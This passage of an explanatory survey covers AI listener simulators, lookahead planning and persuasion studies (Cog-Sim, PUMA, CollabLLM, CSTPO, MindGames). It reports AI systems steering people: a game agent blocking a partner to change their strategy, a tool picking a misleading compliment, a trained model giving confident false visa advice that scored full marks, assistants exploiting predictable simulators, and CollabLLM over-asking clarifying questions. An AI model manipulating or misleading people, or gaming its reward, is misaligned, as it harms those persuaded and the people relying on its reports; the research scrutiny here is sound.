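The listener in the basic model is rather trusting, like the hearer in Cohen and Perrault's theory. She assumes that the speaker is truthful and trying to inform her. The model also needs a list of the other things the speaker might have said, which is easy to make for two sentences but very hard for a whole language. It predicts only what she will believe about the guests, not how she will react, for example by crying or arguing.

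### A simulated listener that can resist

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, built a user simulator, Cog-Sim, to train dialogue agents with a method called CSTPO. Cog-Sim covers more of the listener's mental state, and it combines a language model with fixed rules about how far a single remark can move someone.

The simulated listener has up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4. A separate emotional state includes the name of the emotion and how positive and how aroused the listener feels. The listener also has a fixed profile and three numbers that describe how they respond to persuasion: how much they tend to think arguments through, how far a claim can be from their own view before they stop accepting it, and how far it can be before they reject it.

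After the AI makes a remark, Cog-Sim classifies it by purpose. *Influence* is an attempt to change the listener's mind, *Elicit* asks for information the listener already has, and *Social* covers emotional and relational talk. Only Influence can change the listener's beliefs, desires and intentions, but all three can change the listener's emotions.

This sorting makes the simulator easier to inspect, but real conversation doesn't always fit the categories. A person who answers "what would you do with the money instead?" may change their mind while answering. A joke would presumably count as Social, so under this sorting it couldn't change what the listener believes about the AI. But when John told Sally that the buzzard was a dodo, the effect on her beliefs mattered more than the effect on her mood.

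For an Influence remark, a language model grades its relevance, the quality of its argument, and the strength of surface cues such as credibility or popularity. Low, medium and high become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The simulator then compares two scores, where c is the listener's tendency to think arguments through:

argument score = c × relevance × argument quality

cue score = (1 − c) × cue strength

Suppose an AI asks for a donation from a listener with c = 0.6. The request is highly relevant, and the AI gives a medium-strength argument and mentions that many people have already donated, which is a strong cue. The argument score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 and the cue score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the listener responds mainly to the fact that others have donated. With a strong argument, the argument score rises to about 0.38 and the listener responds mainly to the argument.

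Cog-Sim also compares the claim with the listener's current view, and the listener accepts it, rejects it or stays undecided. The language model proposes a change to the listener's mind, but fixed limits cap how far any one belief, desire or intention can move in a single round. The table shows these limits.

| Main influence | Judgement | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Accept | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
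| Argument | Undecided | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Argument | Reject | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cues | Accept | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cues | Undecided | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cues | Reject | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

A listener who rejects an argument may form a counter-belief and become less willing to donate. Cues can also move an intention twice as far as a belief, so a simulated listener may agree to donate without becoming much more convinced that the charity deserves the money. A simulator that tracked only progress towards a donation would not show this difference between intention and belief.

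Cog-Sim next updates the listener's emotional state. It calculates a target from how well events suit the listener's goals, how able the listener feels to cope and what the listener expects to happen. The listener's positive or negative feeling moves 40% of the way to its target after an Influence or Elicit remark, but only 25% of the way after a Social remark. This rule is odd because it makes moods respond more slowly to jokes than to requests for information. Finally, the language model writes the listener's reply from the updated state.

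Because the program can save the listener's state, the researchers can return to the same moment and try a different remark. They used this to test whether stronger remarks had larger effects, with four levels of strength. In emotional support and charity conversations, the levels ran from weak or missing evidence to relevant evidence and a practical proposal. In bargaining, the buyer asked about the item without making an offer at the weakest level, and offered 95% of the price, 98% or 99%, and the full price at the next three.

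The test used 100 starting points for each kind of conversation and two wordings of each dose. Another language model scored the listener's response from 0 to 3. From the weakest dose to the strongest, the average score rose from 0.60 to 1.55 in emotional support, from 1.12 to 1.87 in charity appeals and from 0.23 to 2.01 in bargaining, and it never fell as the dose increased. Simulators that relied on prompts alone changed less in emotional support and charity appeals. In bargaining, they mostly held out until the buyer offered the full price.

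The result confirms that Cog-Sim's rules produce the orderly behaviour they were written for. But the listeners and the judge were language models, and Ma and colleagues leave calibrating the changes against human conversations to future work. Nobody has yet shown that a good argument moves a real person's belief at most 2.5 times as far when the person accepts it as when they are undecided.

### How simulated listeners differ from people

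One way to check a simulator is to compare what it writes with what people write. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with an established test of customer service agents, in which a language model normally plays the customer. For the study, 451 people first played the customer across 165 airline and retail tasks, and then 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks.

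An index from 0 to 100 combines six measures. Four describe how the customers communicate, and the other two compare how often the agent succeeds with them and how they rate it afterwards. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were mostly too easy to deal with. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong, they were more likely to try another approach than to complain. The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with human customers but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulators also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

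An AI that practised its jokes on simulated listeners like these would get too much polite laughter. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a trial of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human customers were also acting, since each was told what to ask for. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by starting from real conversations between people and chatbots, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. The researchers had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers and gave background information.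 The researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

The measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. For coding, it was 0.028 between two samples of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was wider for writing, where the divergence was 0.020 between samples of real users and 0.466 between real users and the same model. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, did better on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test.

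This comparison can reveal that a simulator has produced the same sort of person 5,000 times, which no single conversation would show because each simulated user may be believable. The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and what background they gave, but differed more in style and in the kinds of conversational move they made. Larger models were not reliably better. A mix of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either was alone.

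Both studies compare behaviour. A simulator could write exactly like a person and still change its mind for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person, so these scores probably overestimate how well simulators predict changes of belief.

### Training against a predictable listener

Simulators don't have to be perfect to be useful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges them by whether people like an assistant better after it has practised on one.

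The researchers trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a human. Another was the same language model, trained further on real people's messages to ChatGPT. After each conversation of up to five rounds, two language models scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal, and this score was the reward. Every assistant had the same judges, scoring instructions and training method, so only the simulated user differed.

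They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better reply and continued from there for at least five rounds. The percentages below are shares of these choices, accounting for ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
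| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-player had no detectable benefit for people, even though it raised the assistant's average score in conversations with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the simulator fitted to real messages, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while an assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. This second assistant also scored 88.7 with the role-player, despite never having trained with it.

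Suh and colleagues explain the failure by treating the user as the part of the environment that determines what happens next. A role-playing model responds in a similar, cooperative way each time, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get annoyed. An assistant that has never encountered this behaviour has had no reason to learn to handle it, and it can earn a high reward from habits that work only with the role-playing model.

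The same thing could happen to a joke-telling machine. If its simulated listener laughs at every pun and asks for another, the machine will learn to tell puns in quick succession. It won't learn to stop when someone groans, because the simulated listener never groans.

More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests and scored by language models, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and giving the role-player personalities such as "impatient" raised it to 61.3%. Training with the simulator fitted to real messages gave a win rate of 68.4%, and a larger fitted simulator raised it to 75.0%. Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, perhaps because a more capable model writes more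 fluently but no more like a user.

The fitted simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and was not significant in maths or coding. That makes sense if the assistant was learning to deal with people. It also suggests that realistic listeners would help more with jokes, which rarely have a correct answer, than with algebra.

Training a simulator on real messages doesn't guarantee realism. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on their index, below most of the general-purpose models. They attribute such specialised simulators' poor results to difficulty following the detailed customer roles. A simulator trained on how people chat with an assistant may be a good practice partner only for that kind of conversation. Suh and colleagues also used very small assistants and mostly judged the writing those assistants helped produce, so their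 percentages may not carry over to larger systems or to persuasion.

### Errors that grow with each cycle

A small error in a transition model matters more when the AI predicts several interaction cycles ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a listener begins at ease and has a 0.8 chance of staying at ease after each teasing joke, but the AI's model puts that chance at 0.95. Once the listener becomes guarded, they stay guarded. The model then overestimates the chance that the listener is still at ease by 0.15 after one joke and by about 0.45 after five.

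| Jokes told | AI's prediction | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The AI expects that the listener will probably enjoy the whole routine, but there is a two-in-three chance that they will be tired of it by the fifth joke. During the conversation, the AI can correct its prediction by watching the listener's reactions. If it is choosing a routine in advance, it has to rely on the reactions its own model predicts.

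Suh and colleagues similarly compared the assistant trained on real messages with one trained on a role-player that had been given real opening messages. In conversations with the role-player, the difference between the assistants stayed about the same from round to round. With the simulator fitted to real messages, both did worse in later rounds, but the one trained on the role-player declined faster because each unfamiliar reply led it further into conversations it had not practiced.

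## Choosing the next remark by looking ahead

An AI that can predict how a joke will change its listener can also choose a joke for that effect. *Lookahead* means predicting how the conversation would go after each possible remark and comparing the results. The *horizon* is the number of interaction cycles the AI considers when choosing. With a horizon of one cycle, the AI tells whichever joke is most likely to get a laugh now. With a longer horizon, it may open with a weaker joke because it expects that joke to make the listener enjoy the next one more.

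### A mild joke before a teasing one

The invented listener from before is at ease with probability 0.6 and otherwise guarded. The AI can tell its teasing joke or a mild joke that gets a laugh half the time in either mood. Each joke can change the listener's mood in a way that depends on their mood when they hear it, but not on whether they laugh.

| Joke | Laugh if at ease | Laugh if guarded | Effect on a listener at ease | Effect on a guarded listener |
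|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing | 0.8 | 0.1 | Stays at ease with probability 0.7 | Stays guarded |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays at ease | Relaxes with probability 0.5 |

The AI's goal is to get as many laughs as possible. If it has time for only one joke, it should tease, because the teasing joke gives 0.52 expected laughs and the mild joke gives 0.50, as calculated earlier.

If the AI has time for two jokes, it has to work backwards from the last one. Let p be the probability that the listener is at ease when they hear the last joke. Teasing them then gives 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p expected laughs, which is more than the mild joke's 0.50 when p is above about 0.57.

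Suppose the AI opens with the mild joke. The reaction reveals nothing about the listener's mood, because people in both moods laugh equally often. But the joke relaxes half of the guarded listeners, so the AI should tease next:

probability at ease: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

second joke, teasing: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66

total: 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16

Now suppose it opens with the teasing joke. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the listener was at ease becomes 0.923 after a laugh and 0.25 after silence. The AI multiplies both by 0.7, because the joke puts some relaxed listeners on their guard:

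after a laugh: 0.923 × 0.7 = 0.646 at ease, so tease again: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.646 = 0.552

after silence: 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 at ease, so switch to the mild joke: 0.50

total: 0.52 + 0.52 × 0.552 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 1.05

If the AI opens with the mild joke instead of the teasing one, it can expect 0.02 fewer laughs from the first joke but about 0.13 more from the second. The longer plan scores higher because the first joke changes the listener's mood. If neither joke affected mood, the teasing joke would be the better opening over two cycles as well, by 1.15 expected laughs to 1.02, because the listener's reaction to it would help the AI choose the second joke.

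The calculation doesn't take into account whether the listener wants to relax. Relaxing them is useful only because relaxed people laugh more at teasing. If guarded people laughed more, the same calculation would lead the AI to keep them guarded.

The best opening also depends on the probability q that the mild joke relaxes a guarded listener, which is hard to measure. Opening with the mild joke gives 1.02 + 0.28q expected laughs, so it is the better choice only if q is above about 0.1. An AI that overestimates q could open with the mild joke when the alternative would get more laughs on average.

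Exact planning soon becomes impractical. With two possible jokes and two possible reactions, there are only eight combinations of first joke, reaction and second joke. With 30 jokes and ten kinds of reaction, there are 9,000, and a third joke raises the number to 2.7 million. Systems that hold real conversations therefore have to take shortcuts.

### Testing drafts on a simulated audience

One shortcut is to write several drafts of a remark, simulate a single reaction to each and pick the best. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, called Explore-Generate-Simulate. The user describes the situation and sets the goal, and a language model, GPT-4, generates advice, writes the drafts and simulates the audience.

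In one of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, a teenager is on a date at a shopping centre. The girl comes out of a changing room in a black denim jacket and asks what he thinks. He doesn't think it suits her at all, but he wants her to enjoy the date. GPT-4 first comes up with three ordinary pieces of advice and an unorthodox one, which is to compliment the joy the jacket brings her rather than the jacket itself. It then writes three drafts for each piece of advice and three for each pair, for a total of 30. Next, it plays the girl and compares the drafts two at a time, and the system picks the one that does best against all the others. The researchers used comparisons because language models often can't distinguish between similar drafts when they score them one by one.

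In the comparison Liu and colleagues print, the simulated girl prefers a draft in which he says he loves how the jacket brings out the sparkle in her eyes and can see how happy it makes her. She takes this to mean that he cares about her feelings. The system has helped him find a compliment that will please her but would also mislead her about what he thinks of the jacket. She has no say in the goal, even though the remark will change what she thinks.

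The researchers tested the system by writing eight scenarios and asking 652 people in the UK to rate the messages from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no effect on the speaker's goal. The chosen messages averaged 6.44, compared with 5.50 for messages GPT-4 wrote without any of the system's steps and 5.89 for those it wrote after reasoning about the situation. These averages count a bargaining scenario twice, once with an unpopular piece of advice removed. The chosen message scored higher than the one GPT-4 wrote without reasoning in six of the eight scenarios, and higher than the one it wrote with reasoning in five.

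The simulated audience helped in some scenarios but not in others. In an argument between a married couple, the average draft scored 6.18 and the chosen one scored 7.80. In a dating scenario, the average draft scored 6.75 and the chosen one 6.70, so picking a draft at random would have worked as well. The simulated girl agreed with the human raters about which of two drafts was better only 43% of the time, compared with 78% agreement in a scenario about sharing secrets.

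The system also overrated clever ideas. When a buyer was haggling over a vase, it favoured offering to promote the seller's work on social media in return for a discount, but people rated drafts with this offer lower on average (5.56) than drafts without it (6.20). The human ratings are also predictions, because the raters only imagined being the girl or the seller, and no real girl or seller received the messages.

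Because the simulated audience reacts only once, this method can't discover that a mild joke now would make a teasing joke work better later.

### Planning each turn with a model of the listener

The PUMA system in *Know You Before You Speak* keeps an explicit model of the listener and uses it to plan every turn. The researchers tested it on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. A simulator named DynPatient played the client, who could be at one of three stages: seeing no problem, seeing one but hesitating, or being ready to act. The researchers set the goal of getting the client to the last stage, called preparation.

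When the client replies, PUMA's state estimate should become the set of probabilities q that minimises this quantity:

D(q ‖ p̃) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here p̃ is the transition model's prediction from before the client replied, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure the distinctiveness of a pun. The divergence keeps the new estimate close to the prediction. The other term, averaged over q, favours states that make the reply o likely. If the system could search every possible q, the minimum would be exactly the answer from Bayes' rule, such as 0.92 after a laugh at the teasing joke. This form avoids the sum over every possible state that Bayes' rule requires.

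To choose its next remark, PUMA should pick the action a with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(a) = E[H(s′ | o′, a)] + E[−ln p_pref(o′)]

Here, s′ is the next state and o′ is the next reply. Both averages are over the replies the listener model predicts. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the AI is sure of the state and highest when all states seem equally likely. The entropy term is low for remarks that should leave the AI with a clear idea of the listener's state. The preference term is low for remarks that should lead to the replies the designers want, because p_pref gives those replies a high probability.

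The derivation of G leaves something out. The full formula also subtracts the uncertainty the AI would have about the next state before hearing the reply, so that it measures what the reply teaches. *Know You Before You Speak* drops this part because it supposedly hardly varies from one remark to another. In the joke example, it varies a good deal:

| Opening joke | Uncertainty before the reaction | Uncertainty after the reaction | Learned from the reaction |
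|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teasing | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The AI learns from the listener's reaction to the teasing joke but not from the reaction to the mild one. The entropy term in G is still lower for the mild joke (0.50, against 0.56 for the teasing one), because most listeners are at ease after it and the AI can be fairly sure of their mood. A planner that uses the shortened formula can therefore lower its uncertainty by making the listener more predictable, without learning anything about them.

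PUMA approximates these formulas by prompting a language model, without instructing it to calculate G. For each choice, the model receives the client's estimated stage, notes on how this client talks and responds, and a list of 17 counselling moves, such as asking an open question or giving information. PUMA instructs the model to consider what information is still needed and what would best advance the client towards change, then return the name of one move.

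The formula covers only one reply ahead, but it can still produce a patient approach. In one simulated session, the client smokes and is afraid to give an inhaler to a child with asthma. Two competing systems kept asking how the client felt and were still stuck after 20 turns. PUMA explored the client's worries for its first three turns, while the client's readiness to change fell slightly. It then explained what inhalers do and turned the conversation to second-hand smoke, and the client was ready to act by the eighth turn.

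With the small model Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9% of the simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52% for the best competing system. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 59%. When the researchers removed the step that chooses an action by expected free energy, the Qwen version's result fell to 62.1%. The Qwen percentages for PUMA with and without this step are consistent with a test of 29 clients, which would make the difference four clients.

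DynPatient's rules may also suit PUMA's approach. A client's readiness rises mainly when the counsellor says something close in meaning to a sentence in the client's profile, and repeating the same point raises it less each time. A counsellor that keeps raising new topics will do well under these rules, and PUMA's prompt includes an instruction to avoid repeating the same action. *Know You Before You Speak* uses the simulator only to compare systems and doesn't treat the results as evidence that PUMA would help real clients.

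PUMA's predictions were tested on transcripts of real counselling sessions. It correctly predicted whether a client's next remark would favour change, resist it or do neither 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.0% for a larger model that simply read the conversation. PUMA therefore has some ability to predict how a client will respond, but it bases its plans on predictions that are wrong almost half the time.

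### Training a model to look ahead

Developers can also build looking ahead into training, so that the finished system has learned which actions tend to lead to better results later. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) did this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using movements in a game instead of words. In a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. The researchers set the reward so that a soup containing only tomatoes was worth double.

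The program learned from recordings of people playing in pairs, with 20 games for each kitchen layout. It used a partner's recent behaviour to estimate their *latent strategy*, such as heading for the onions. It also learned how its own moves could change that strategy. In one game, it blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner went for the tomatoes. The program then returned to its own work.

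Ten people played with the program, and the pairs scored more than when the same people played with programs that ignored the partner's strategy. When paired with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the program did, all the programs scored about the same, so the extra points had come from changing what people did and not from better cooking.

The program could learn to influence people from recordings in which nobody had tried to influence anyone. In a related experiment, it put a plate on a counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup instead. The recordings contained no example of this, but they did show people putting plates down by mistake and people picking up nearby plates, and the program combined the two. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", since a program with the wrong objective can make people perform worse.

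For conversation, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained a language model with a reward that depends on what happens after each reply. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply m is:

MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + what follows)]

The average is over simulated continuations of the conversation. R is a score for success at the user's task, plus a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the researchers stop each one after a fixed number of further turns.

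Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't want. CollabLLM instead replies with a question about which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge that sees only the two replies rates the finished program as more helpful. When the simulation includes two more turns, the question receives a much higher reward because the user's answer leads to a program that works.

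GPT-4o-mini played the users. Each had a hidden goal that the researchers took from an existing article, coding problem or maths problem. The simulated user's goal determined part of the reward, but the researchers themselves chose to reward brief and interactive conversations.

The trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, solved 16.5% of the maths problems in conversation with simulated users. The original model solved 11.0%, or 12.5% when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions. In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI's help, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

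This result is better than that of Suh and colleagues, who later tried training on a role-playing language model and found no detectable benefit for people. The two studies used different models, rewards and tests, so it isn't clear whether the lookahead explains the better result.

Learning to ask questions also made the model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and gave a direct answer to 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. One participant in the writing study complained that the model had asked for information they had already given.

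The CSTPO method, from Ma and colleagues, examines in more detail what made a remark succeed. It trains a model against their simulated listener, Cog-Sim. It also returns to saved moments in a conversation, tries other remarks, and runs each new version of the conversation to its end.

At each saved moment, the model tries two strategies and two wordings of each. In the joke example, a strategy might be "tease" and a wording would be the actual joke. The program keeps two forecasts of the conversation's final score. V is the forecast before the model has chosen a strategy, and U is the forecast after it has chosen one but before it has chosen the words. It then calculates:

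credit for the strategy = average final score over its wordings − V

credit for the wording = final score with that wording − U

Suppose V is 0.5 and U for teasing is 0.6. The joke that the model told led to a final score of 0.8, and another teasing joke from the same moment led to 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The strategy gets a credit of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the wording of the joke gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the model had told the other joke, the strategy would still have gotten 0.1, but the wording would have gotten 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Training would then make the model more likely to tease but less likely to use those words.

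Each of the three kinds of conversation had its own goal, and a language model judged the outcome. In emotional support, the score depended on whether the listener felt better and had a workable plan. In charity appeals, the score was 1 if the listener made a firm promise to donate and 0 otherwise. In bargaining, the model played the buyer and scored higher for getting a lower price. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average scores out of 1, alongside the best result from several prompting and planning methods that used the larger GPT-5.5.

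| Version | Emotional support | Charity appeals | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with Cog-Sim | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Trained without separate credit | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
| Trained with forecasts that ignore the listener's mental state | 0.605 | 0.440 | 0.477 |
| Full CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| Best GPT-5.5 method | 0.632 | 0.450 | 0.489 |

When training did not credit strategy and wording separately, the model ended up worse than it started. Letting the forecasts use the simulated listener's mental state also helped, but less. All the gains are modest. The test had 100 conversations of each kind, so the improvement in charity appeals amounts to four more promises to donate.

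Training also changed how the model tried to influence people. In charity appeals, the share of remarks in which it pushed directly for a donation rose from 25.8% to 33.6%. In emotional support, the share in which it offered comfort rose from 43.2% to 54.4%.

Five graduate students compared the model's conversations with those of three GPT-5.5 methods without knowing which was which. They found the model more persuasive than all three in charity appeals, but less natural than plain GPT-5.5. The model was talking to Cog-Sim, so the students' judgements don't show whether it would persuade a real person.

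A conversation can also score highly despite containing bad advice. In one emotional support conversation, a new graduate in the United States wanted to travel instead of studying medicine. The model assured the graduate that they qualified for a British working visa and should hear back in about three months. The graduate left excited, with a plan to apply, and the conversation got full marks. The reward covered the listener's mood and plans but not whether the model's statements were true. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the visa advice as overconfident and in need of checking.

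### Cost, simulators and inspection

These systems differ in when they look ahead and in whose reactions they rely on.

| System | When it looks ahead | Who played the listener | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-Generate-Simulate | Before each message | GPT-4 | The speaker |
| PUMA | At every turn | DynPatient | The researchers |
| Hong and colleagues' program | In training | People, in recordings and tests | The researchers |
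| CollabLLM | In training | GPT-4o-mini, then people in a test | The simulated user and the researchers |
| CSTPO | In training | Cog-Sim | The researchers |

Explore-Generate-Simulate needs the most computation per remark. In the study, each simulated audience judged every pair of drafts three times, so 30 drafts, which make 435 pairs, required 1,305 comparisons per audience for one message. That may be acceptable for a company's statement after a plane crash, one of the study's scenarios, but not for a reply in a live conversation. PUMA needs only a few calls to a language model per turn.

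CollabLLM and CSTPO reply as quickly as ordinary language models because the computation-heavy part, simulating conversations, happens during training. For emotional support, CSTPO simulates 13 full or partial conversations from each starting point. With ten starting points per training step and 250 steps, the total is 32,500 conversations of up to 30 turns each.

An inaccurate simulator causes different problems in each design. In Explore-Generate-Simulate, it may recommend a poor draft, but the speaker can read and reject it. PUMA's listener model can also be wrong, but the system revises it after every reply, so a real client's answers could correct some of its mistakes. In CollabLLM and CSTPO, the model learns the simulator's errors during training, and a real listener's objections won't correct them. Hong and colleagues avoided simulators by training their program on recordings, but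 it could learn only from situations the recordings covered.

Planning at the time of speaking also leaves a fuller record for outsiders to read. Explore-Generate-Simulate produces the advice, the rejected drafts and the simulated audience's reasons for its preferences. PUMA records its estimate of the client's stage and its rules about how this client responds to each kind of move. A supervisor could notice, for example, that PUMA had misread a client's short answers as resistance. But PUMA's language model returns only the name of the chosen move, so the supervisor can see the information it had but not why it chose that move.

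Developers can also train a model to write down its plan. Zhang and Jaitly (2025), in *SAGE*, trained a chatbot to describe the user's emotional state and its own intended move before each reply. An operator can adjust the intended move directly. For example, making words such as "humor" and "joke" more likely in it makes the conversation funnier. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Dynamic Cognitive Planning for Cognitive-Functional Dialogue*, describe an emotional support system that records events and the feelings they caused, such as missed deadlines and high stress. It then writes a goal for the current turn and a list of moves to achieve it. The larger aim, or "preset target state", is fixed before the conversation starts.

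A model trained with CSTPO shows only the name of its strategy, such as "Inquiry" or "Donate Request", before each remark. The saved listener states and forecasts existed only in training, and the finished model works from the conversation alone. CollabLLM outputs only its reply, so nobody could tell from a transcript whether it asked a question because the request was unclear or because questions had earned high rewards in training. An outsider would need the training code, which contains the reward and the horizon, to find out. Shortening that horizon is one proposed safeguard against unwanted influence, but no single reply would show whether it had been shortened.

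## How well current systems plan around minds, and how far they change them

A chatbot can persuade a listener by working out what that person believes and wants, or just by using arguments that work on most people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a game designed to separate these abilities by making general-purpose arguments fail.

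### A game of selective disclosure

In each game, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, and the persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as a school's budget, its students' choice of meals and animal welfare, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target lacks four. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and it chooses the proposal that best fits those preferences, based on the facts it has.

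The table shows an invented game that follows this pattern. The target likes all three things and doesn't know the facts marked "hidden".

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score at the start | Score with all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | No effect | Rises (hidden) | 0 | 1 |
| B | Rises (hidden) | Rises (hidden) | No effect | 0 | 2 |
| C | Rises | Falls (hidden) | No effect | 1 | 0 |

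Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target starts out preferring C. If the persuader says only that A is good for animals, A and C tie, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader adds that C reduces student choice, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also describes B's advantages, the target chooses B. So the persuader has to disclose the first two facts and withhold two others.

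Someone who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with this probability:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The factor (7/9)ⁿ is the chance that n disclosures all avoid the two harmful facts. The bracket is the chance that both useful facts are disclosed, given that every disclosure comes from the other seven facts. The product is highest at six disclosures, where it is 7.5%.

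In the original experiment, the target was a bot that gave scripted replies. GPT-4o sorted each message to the bot by whether it disclosed a fact or asked what the bot knew or valued. The bot answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and believed every fact the persuader gave it. Rhetoric had no effect on it. In some games, the persuader could see what the bot knew and valued, so one well-chosen message was enough to win. In the others, the persuader had to ask for this information, judge when it had enough and then choose what to disclose. Moore and colleagues treat success in these games as a sign of planning theory of mind.

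OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of the games in which it could see the bot's mental state, while people won 22% of such games. When the state was hidden, the 124 human participants won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a stronger reasoning model from April 2025, and then replaced the bot with people. The table shows the share of games each persuader won.

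| Target | Target's mental state | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

o3 did no better against the bot with a hidden state than someone disclosing facts at random. It also disclosed too much for this game. It averaged 5.3 disclosures and 4.7 questions about the bot's knowledge or values, while people averaged 2.5 disclosures and 6.1 questions.

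In one conversation, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It checked the bot's preferences about these effects only afterwards, and the bot opposed both. o3 later claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, but the game gives only the direction of each effect, and the bot ignored the claim.

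People also gained more than the language models from a longer conversation. In the 2025 study, no people had won after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

The human average of 29% is good evidence that some people can plan in this way, but not that most people do. Some participants won every game they played and others won none. People also did no better when they could see the bot's state, which should have made the game much easier. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions.

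Four variations on the 2025 game help explain why the models failed. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about the bot's preferences didn't help. Showing it an example of a winning game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. When it had to choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see the bot's state from the start. Each variation had only 20 games, but the difference is large. o1-preview could use the answers once it had asked the right questions, but it usually hadn't asked them. Models without o1-preview's extended reasoning also asked more questions in these variations but didn't win more often, so they must have had trouble using the answers as well as asking the questions.

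### Why people were easier to persuade

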